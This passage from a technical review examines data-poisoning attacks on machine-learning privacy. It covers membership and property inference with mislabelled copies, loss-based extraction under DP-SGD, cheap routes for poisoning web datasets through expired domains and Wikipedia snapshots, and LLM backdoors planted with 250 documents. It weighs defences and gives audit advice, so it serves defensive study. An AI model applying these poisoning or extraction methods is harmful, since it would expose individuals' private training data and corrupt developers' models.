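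Properties of the whole dataset are an extreme case of repetition. To change the share of women in 1,000 records from 40% to 60%, someone would have to change 200 records. Even with a strict epsilon of 0.1, the combined factor would be at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Chase and colleagues therefore say that differential privacy does not prevent their attack, though they did not test this. They also knew of no general defence against property inference. The noise might indirectly weaken their attack, which works best on models that learn the data's patterns well, but it would do so by making the model less accurate.

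Differential privacy does limit SNAP's test of whether any record has a given property. If only one record has it, the test amounts to membership inference, and the limit applies in full. If ten records have it, epsilon is effectively ten times as large, so the limit is weaker.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Chaudhari and colleagues tested Chameleon, their label-only attack, against models trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10.

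| Epsilon | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no privacy) | 84.3% | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 57.6% | 6.1% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 56.8% | 0% | 0.59 |
| 16 | 56.4% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 54.8% | 0% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 49.4% | 0% | 0.52 |

Training with differential privacy weakened the Chameleon attack even at an epsilon of 100, which is too high to guarantee any privacy in practice. Chameleon identified only about a quarter as many training-set members as it did without differential privacy. This result applies only to Chameleon, and a better attack might identify more.

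The zeros also need careful interpretation, since random guessing would find 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Chameleon counts wrong labels among a few dozen answers, so many records can tie for the best score. If more than 1% of non-members are among them, any threshold that flags a member will exceed the 1% false-positive rate. This probably explains why, at an epsilon of 16, the attack found no members even at a 5% false-positive rate but found 14.2% of them at 10%. The AUC is a better guide, and at an epsilon of 4 it was close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

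Accuracy fell by 35 percentage points in all, with nearly 27 of those lost at an epsilon of 100. A model's owner would have little reason to choose such a loose privacy limit, because it still causes most of the loss in accuracy. Chaudhari and colleagues trained the private models without the usual flipped and cropped copies of images, which may account for some of the loss.

Other set-ups lose less accuracy. Chen and colleagues used a public feature extractor and trained only a small classifier privately. With an epsilon of about 3, their poisoned models based on ResNet50 were 73.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the unprotected ones. That agrees better with Domingo-Ferrer's 2025 estimate that meaningful protection lowers accuracy by ten points or more. The drop to 49.4% is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy private training must lose, though even a ten-point loss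 would rule it out for many products.

### Does Loss Landscape Poisoning get past DP-SGD?

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that differential privacy, "as currently deployed", does not stop their attack. They agree that it stops the poisoned model from writing out the secret. Instead, they look for traces of the secret in the model's losses, with a method they call Direct Loss Region Probing. For each candidate number $s$, the attacker calculates

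$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\text{average loss on numbers close to } s \;-\; \text{loss on } s}{\text{loss on } s}.$$

If the loss is 4 on a candidate and averages 6 on its neighbours, the candidate's score is 0.5. The poison is meant to make the loss lower on the secret than on its neighbours, so the attacker picks the candidate with the highest score.

They tried this on one secret in GPT-2 Small. The table shows the results for poisoned models. The noise level is relative to the cap on each record's gradient. The third column shows the loss on new text, and the fourth shows how many standard deviations the secret's score was above the decoys' average.

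| Noise level | Epsilon | Loss on new text | Secret's score compared with decoys | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranked first only in the last two rows, where epsilon is infinite and the models had no meaningful privacy guarantee for the attack to break. Training nominally used DP-SGD, but the noise in the last row was 4,100 times weaker than at an epsilon of 10.

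At an epsilon of 10, the secret scored below the average decoy. Al Mamun and colleagues still count the attack as a success because the secret ranked in the top 100, but they don't state how many candidates they ranked. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of candidates outscored the secret, so it could be in the top 100 only if there were about 130 candidates or fewer. A candidate picked at random from a pool of 130 would also have about a 75% chance of being in the top 100. If the pool was the secret plus 100 decoys, the number used for each secret elsewhere in the paper, only the lowest-ranked candidate would have fallen outside the top 100.

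The limit on extraction supports this reading. If the attacker had ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers, an epsilon of 10 would have limited the chance of finding the secret in the top 100 to at most 0.22% plus delta. A real attacker also has no short list known to contain the secret.

Al Mamun and colleagues report that the secret never reached the top 100 in clean models trained with the same noise levels, which seems to show that the poison had an effect even at an epsilon of 10. But the comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how they ranked the candidates, and they give no scores for the clean models. With 130 or fewer candidates, a secret that had no effect on the model should still have reached the top 100 by chance in most of the six tests.

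The results in the table also come from the stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker changes the training loss, so they don't show how well an attacker who only contributes data would do with this method.

Their explanation is that DP-SGD limits a record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss surface. This is wrong, because the parameters determine the loss on every possible input. The limit covers anything calculated from the trained model, including any score an attacker derives from those losses. However much the poison changes the loss surface, the secret record's effect on it stays within the limit.

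The experiment does give a useful warning that an owner who checks only what a model writes could wrongly think it safe. In the two models where the secret ranked first, the most likely completion was still not the secret. An owner might also be tempted to keep the noise very low, because the model at an epsilon of 10 was nearly useless. If the loss is the usual average per token, that model typically gave the right next token a probability of under 1%, compared with about 49% in the last row. Clean models lost just as much quality, so the noise caused the loss, not the poison. Al Mamun and colleagues have a fair point about how much quality is lost to privacy in this set-up, but they have not shown that an attacker can evade the guarantee.

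### Capping a record's loss

DP-SGD with almost no noise does little besides cap each record's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested *loss clipping*, a similar defence that needs less computation. If a record's loss exceeds a fixed maximum, loss clipping scales the loss down before the model learns from it.

A cap of 1 affects every record whose correct label gets a confidence below about 37%, which includes most targets of an attack with many mislabelled copies. In the earlier ship example, a model that never trained on the photograph gave "ship" a confidence of at most 2.4%, a loss of at least 3.7. The cap would reduce the real photograph's influence on the model to about a quarter or less, so it could no longer offset the false labels.

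The defence worked well against that attack. One mislabelled copy per target still helped the attacker, but further copies made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. Membership inference without poisoning remained almost as successful as before. Lowering the maximum to 0.001 brought the unpoisoned attack close to guessing, but poisoning then raised the share of members found at low false-positive rates by up to three times. The lower maximum also reduced the model's accuracy by four percentage points.

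Loss clipping failed against the untargeted attack, in which a dishonest partner supplies half of the data under a single false label. Capping the loss at 1 had no effect, probably because a model trained on equal numbers of ships labelled "ship" and "truck" gives "ship" a confidence of about 50%, or a loss of 0.69, which is already below the cap. A much lower cap severely reduced the poisoned model's accuracy.

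The two attacks need different caps, and an owner does not know which attack to expect. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit does not depend on the attacker's strategy.

### Measures against overfitting

Chen and colleagues tested DP-SGD alongside two ordinary measures against overfitting. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data has not improved for three passes. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which makes the model less likely to fit individual records closely. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, averaged over attacks on each of the ten classes.

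| Defence | AUC: no poison | AUC: dirty-label | AUC: clean-label | Accuracy: no poison | Accuracy: dirty-label | Accuracy: clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 84.8% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 77.1% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| L2 regularisation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 82.8% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 3 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 70.5% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

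Regularisation, DP-SGD and early stopping each removed most of the attack's effect. Chen and colleagues prefer regularisation, which lowered the AUC as much as DP-SGD did and reduced accuracy by only two to four points. With early stopping, poisoned models were five to eight points more accurate than clean ones for all five feature extractors, which is odd because mislabelled images should not improve a model. The clean and poisoned runs probably differed in some other way, so the effect of early stopping on accuracy is uncertain.

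These results do not show that regularisation can replace differential privacy. Chen and colleagues' attack relies on the model overfitting a whole class, so regularisation, which reduces overfitting, is well suited to stopping it. Their attacker also did not adapt to the defence.

The models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were also trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, yet eight mislabelled copies still exposed most of the targets. A stronger penalty might have helped, and an owner could easily add one even though the benefit is uncertain.

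### Filtering and removing duplicates

An owner could also try to remove the poison before training, which Chen and colleagues left for later work. Mislabelled copies of a photograph look easy to find, since a model trained on trusted data would be almost certain that a ship labelled "truck" is a ship.

However, a badly designed filter can reveal more than it hides. Suppose the owner deletes any image that appears with two different labels. If the owner has the real photograph of the ship, its label conflicts with the label on the attacker's copies, so the filter removes both the photograph and the copies. With no mislabelled copies in its training data, the model will probably still label the photograph "ship". If the owner does not have the photograph, the filter keeps the copies, and the model learns to label it "truck". A single predicted label could then reveal whether the photograph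 was in the owner's data.

DP-SGD would not fix this leak, because its guarantee holds only if one record's presence does not change which other records enter training. A safer filter would evaluate each record without using the rest of the private data, for example with a model trained on other data. It would also discard some legitimate records that are unusual or wrongly labelled.

Removing exact duplicates (records with the same input and label) would leave the attacker with one mislabelled copy per target. For an attacker who reads confidence scores, one copy is far less useful than eight. Chameleon would lose less because it needs fewer copies. An attacker could alter each copy slightly to avoid an exact match, though altered copies work less well. Removing duplicates can also help honest users, because differential privacy assumes that a secret appears only once, and removing duplicates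 brings a repeated secret closer to that.

Other kinds of poison would be harder to recognise:

- In the property attacks, the poisoned records describe plausible people with plausible labels, such as a saleswoman with a high income. An owner might notice that there are too many of them, but no single record is obviously false.
- The biographies used in neural phishing are ordinary readable text.
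- The strings in front of Al Mamun and colleagues' decoys may be unreadable, which would make those records easier to find. The decoys all contain different numbers, so removing exact duplicates would not catch them.

In federated learning, the server can filter participants' updates instead of their records. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four such filters against one malicious participant among ten, again with GPT-2 Small.

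| Filter | How it judges updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | Keeps those closest to one another | Kept the malicious update and removed honest ones |
| FreqFed | Groups them by their low-frequency components | Could not tell the malicious update from the others |
| Mesas | Applies several statistical tests and distance measures | Removed the malicious update, but several honest ones too |
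| AlignIns | Compares their directions with the overall direction | Removed only the malicious update |

M-Krum failed even when it kept only three of the ten updates, which suggests that the malicious update was closer to the honest ones than they were to each other. AlignIns stopped the attack completely, but the attacker had not tried to disguise the direction of the update. These filters also need a separate update from each participant, so they do not help an owner who trains one model on a pool of contributed records.

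### Training a separate model for each party

Poisoned records are also harder to look for when partners use secure multiparty computation (MPC), because the servers cannot read the data. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) propose in *SafeNet* that the partners never pool their data for training.

1. Each partner sets aside some records for testing and trains a model on the rest.
2. The partners split their models and test records into random-looking pieces and send them to the servers.
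3. Using MPC, the servers measure every model's accuracy on the combined test records and discard those below a threshold.
4. To answer a query, the servers run the remaining models and return the label with the most votes, without revealing the individual votes.

Chaudhari and colleagues designed SafeNet mainly to stop poisoners from causing errors. When 20 partners trained one model together in the usual way, a single dishonest partner could plant a backdoor that always worked. SafeNet withstood such attacks with up to nine dishonest partners. For one neural network, it also trained 39 times faster than an existing four-server protocol, because training no longer requires the slow cryptography.

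Chaudhari and colleagues knew of the early work on poisoning attacks against privacy, and their threat model for SafeNet includes an attacker who uses poison to learn about other partners' data. A mislabelled photograph makes the real one more influential only if the same model trains on both. In SafeNet each partner trains its own model, so the poison stays in the dishonest partner's model and an honest record affects only one vote. Chaudhari and colleagues say that limiting each record's influence in this way gives a provable privacy guarantee.

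Some leakage remains possible. If two of three partners work together, they could make one of their models answer "ship" and the other "truck" for a chosen photograph, so that the third partner's vote decides the result. This would give them label-only access to the honest partner's model. That model would have no poison in its training data, so they would be in a much weaker position than a dishonest partner is when everyone trains on pooled data. However, each partner's model trains on fewer records, so it may overfit more and leak more to ordinary membership inference.

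The approach depends on knowing who supplied each record. A company that collects data from anonymous users could instead divide its records at random into 20 parts and train a model on each, but poisoned records could then end up in the same part as the target. If the attacker adds eight mislabelled copies of the target, there is a 34% chance that at least one does, and adding more copies raises that chance.

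## Do the assumptions hold for models trained today?

The attacks assume that an outsider can add training records and later query the model, that the outsider cannot read the rest of the training data, and that the model retains something about a single record. Language models pre-trained on the web meet the first condition but often not the other two. Models fine-tuned on data from many users or customers fit better, though the evidence about them comes from experiments on fairly small models.

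### Getting poison into web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to poison datasets collected from the web. The first works because many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures again. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

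The second way is to exploit Wikipedia's snapshots. Moderators usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even after moderators undo it on the site.

Forty thousand records would be plenty for an attack with mislabelled copies or for SNAP's test of whether a group is present, since each needs only a handful. But SNAP used 0.4% of the training set to measure the size of a small group, 40 times the share that $60 would buy. Buying a domain also does not let an attacker change the captions, so to plant mislabelled copies they would have to find several entries that already have a suitable wrong caption and serve the target's picture at those addresses.

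A more basic obstacle is that little in a public dataset is secret. Anyone can download the LAION list and look for a picture in it without attacking a model. Poisoned web data threatens privacy mainly when a developer mixes it with private data or when a company later fine-tunes the poisoned model on its own documents, as in neural phishing.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks and found no evidence of any. They searched LAION-400M and an older image dataset for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. The only match belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. But they checked only these two datasets, with data from no later than 2022, and their method could not have detected a dishonest partner or a poisoned chat log. A privacy attack can also leave a model working normally, so its owner may never notice. Chase, Tramèr, Panda and their colleagues measured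 leaks only from models they had trained and poisoned themselves.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Training sets keep growing, but poisoning them may not take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pre-trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

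The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

Both this study and the one on web datasets measured changes in a model's behaviour, but neither measured leakage. The finding about 250 documents carries over to some privacy attacks better than to others. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict the poison. Adding clean data does not contradict mislabelled copies of one unusual record either. But in a property attack, honest records with the property dilute the poison, so the attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows. A privacy attack also requires the model to learn from the honest record, which may appear only once, whereas the model learned the backdoor from 250 documents.

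Souly and colleagues also did not show a complete attack on a finished product. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any would survive the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes.

### What pre-trained models leak without poison

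The best evidence that pre-training protects individual records comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 language models to run LiRA properly, with 128 shadow models per attack. Each target model was trained for one pass over an amount of web text suited to its size, as is common in large training runs. The AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Hardly any attacker could afford to train 128 shadow models for a much larger target, so a real attack would probably do worse.

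When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They also found that texts seen late in training tended to be easier to detect, which fits the rapid forgetting that limited neural phishing.

Extraction can succeed where membership inference is weak. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages from commercial models and, in a few cases, entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody had poisoned the training data for this purpose. But the researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily, and popular books presumably appear on the web many times, so the result is poor evidence about whether a private message that appears once could be extracted.

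### What fine-tuned models leak without poison

Fine-tuning is riskier because the datasets are smaller and developers often make several passes over them. How much a model leaks also depends on which parameters the developer trains. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts all of them. *LoRA*, the most widely used alternative that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Ilić and colleagues compared the two on the same collection of news articles. The table shows the share of members they identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

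| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the smallest model, LoRA made the attack little better than guessing. The protection was weaker for larger models and varied with the data. On a different news dataset, the attack found 46.7% of members in a Llama 2 model trained with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings might leak more or less.

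*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) also warns against treating LoRA as a defence. Ran and colleagues trained LoRA models cautiously to avoid overfitting, yet their attacks still reached AUCs of up to 0.775 by using the public original model for comparison. Their attacker has the model's parameters. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs less, but it still needs the probability of every word in a text that the attacker supplies. Ran and colleagues note that commercial services generally do not reveal these probabilities.

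An attacker who sees only generated text depends heavily on secrets being repeated in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times in the data they used to fine-tune four small models with LoRA. From Llama 3.2 they extracted 16% of those that appeared 5 times, 64% at 10 times and 95% at 20. From Gemma 3 they extracted almost none at 10 repetitions and 62% at 50. In a separate test on Gemma 2 that used the same 50 secrets at every repetition count, they extracted none after one appearance and 90% after 10.

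These numbers suggest that poisoning could matter most for secrets that appear once in fine-tuning data. Such secrets seem fairly safe from someone who only queries the model, and they are the ones that poisoners try to expose. LoRA may not protect them much, since Al Mamun and colleagues' attack succeeded even against Llama models with only adapters trained, though that training made many passes over the data.

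The same gap exists for image classifiers. Jebreel and Sánchez found that good training practice removes most leakage, but they did not poison the data. Chameleon, a poisoning attack, still worked against a fine-tuned pre-trained network.

### Why pooled fine-tuning data is the closest match

Developers already collect fine-tuning data from people they cannot vet. Furukawa and Oprea list several well-known examples. Contractors wrote the problems in the mathematics dataset GSM8K, the chatbot Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared online, and the WildChat project offered a free chatbot and kept the conversations. In such a scheme, an attacker can both contribute data and query the finished product as an ordinary user. If the company keeps the collected data private, the attacker can also gain from inferring what it contains.

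The amount of poison is also realistic. Furukawa and Oprea used 50 poisoned contributions, about 1% of the training set, which one user could easily submit. They tried to find the poison with existing methods for detecting anomalies and filtering data. The best method had an F1 score of only 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned records, which look like ordinary mathematics questions. Their attack also extracted more than an existing one in which a malicious supplier plants a backdoor in the model before the company fine-tunes it.

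But this attack works only if the company trains one model on contributions from many people and gives outsiders access to it. For the largest leaks, the company must also train on the users' questions, not only the answers. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer does not expose one customer's data to another in this way. Probably the most common kind of attacker, one who could only chat with an existing assistant, gained little. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but they acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

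Joint projects between organisations are the other case that fits the assumptions well, because each partner contributes many records and usually receives the finished model. The main doubt is whether a partner would want to attack, since a hospital or bank that poisons a shared model risks being identified among the few suspects.

### Poison that makes membership tests wrong

Poison can also make a membership test unreliable as evidence. *What Really is a Member?*, by Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, gives two examples. A novelist who wants to sue a developer could plant text that makes a test wrongly report that the novel was in the training data. Someone who wants to discredit a developer could make a fairness audit wrongly conclude that the developer left a minority group's records out of the training data.

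They count a text as a member if the training set contains it or a close variant, for example one that shares seven consecutive tokens with it. The attacker can then cause two kinds of error:

- To hide a member, they replace it with a variant that still counts as close but hardly affects the test.
- To create a false member, they plant texts that are not close by the agreed definition but affect the model much as the real text would.

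Before poisoning, the best of five membership inference tests had an AUC of 0.647 on a language model fine-tuned on text containing personal details. After poisoning, the same test had an AUC of 0.089, which means a random non-member scored higher than a random member about 91% of the time.

A theorem explains why the best test did worst. Let $A$ be the test's average score for a text when it is a member minus its average score when it is not. Let $A_{\text{poison}}$ be the same difference after the attacker has done as much damage as possible. Then

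$$A + A_{\text{poison}} \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the poison falls short of imitating the texts it is meant to imitate. Suppose that members normally score 0.3 higher than non-members. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta$ is 0, and poisoning makes members score at least 0.3 *lower*. A test that separates the two groups more widely on clean data is then wrong by a wider margin on poisoned data. The trade-off has force only if the attacker can find good imitations, which the theorem does not guarantee but the experiments suggest is often possible.

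The attacker in these experiments is stronger than a contributor, because they can see the whole training set and replace records in it. Someone who can only add data could not hide a member by the first method, but they could still create false members. When only exact copies counted as members, creating false members was enough to lower the best test's AUC from 0.625 to 0.022. This took ten poisoned texts for each of about 500 non-members, or roughly 5% of the training data.

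### Planting data to prove that a model used it

The owner of a dataset can also use this technique. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes how to mark a collection of texts before publishing it, so that the owner can later tell whether a language model trained on it.

1. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens.
2. They search for texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair, and scatter these through the dataset. Neither the prompt nor the response appears there, so a developer cannot block the response by filtering out memorized text.
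3. They enter the prompt into a suspect model and check whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely predictions.

Because the response is random, the owner can calculate the false-positive rate exactly, without shadow models. A model that never trained on the marked texts has an $\ell/V$ chance of including a given token in its top $\ell$ predictions, where $V$ is its vocabulary size. With 20 predictions and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance of matching all five tokens of a response is about $10^{-17}$. Bouaziz and colleagues planted four such secrets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using less than 0.005% of the tokens. The probability of getting their result by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

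This is data poisoning followed by black-box inference, and it worked on models trained from scratch. But it reveals only whether the model learned from the planted texts, and nothing about anyone else's data. It does not prove that the developer used the rest of the dataset, because the developer could have collected copies of the marked texts from elsewhere.

The marks are also easy to remove. They look like gibberish, and a standard text-quality program rated them all as low quality. The owner must know which tokenizer the developer will use. The owner also cannot protect a dataset that is already public.

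### What auditors should test

Testing typical records in a clean model measures what an outsider can learn by querying it. If outsiders can also contribute data, the auditor needs a second test. They could include ordinary records in half of a set of training runs, add mislabelled copies or false continuations of those records to every run, and compare the detection rate with that of the same experiment without poison. This requires additional training, but a clean test cannot replace it, because poisoning most exposes the records that seem safest in a clean model.

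The auditor should also use the owner's planned fine-tuning method, given the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If extraction is the main concern, the auditor should measure it directly. Noor and colleagues tested whether standard privacy scores could predict which of their planted secrets they could extract. A recent membership test did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, and the loss on the secret reached an AUC of only 0.69. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

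One run is not enough to identify the people most at risk. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates changes considerably between runs, although LiRA's ranking of records remains informative.

Even a careful audit gives only a lower bound on the risk, because another attacker might design better poison. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 5, Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts, even secrets that appeared 50 times. But the formal guarantee is far too weak to protect a secret repeated that often, so the audit's only evidence of protection is that these particular attacks failed on clean data.
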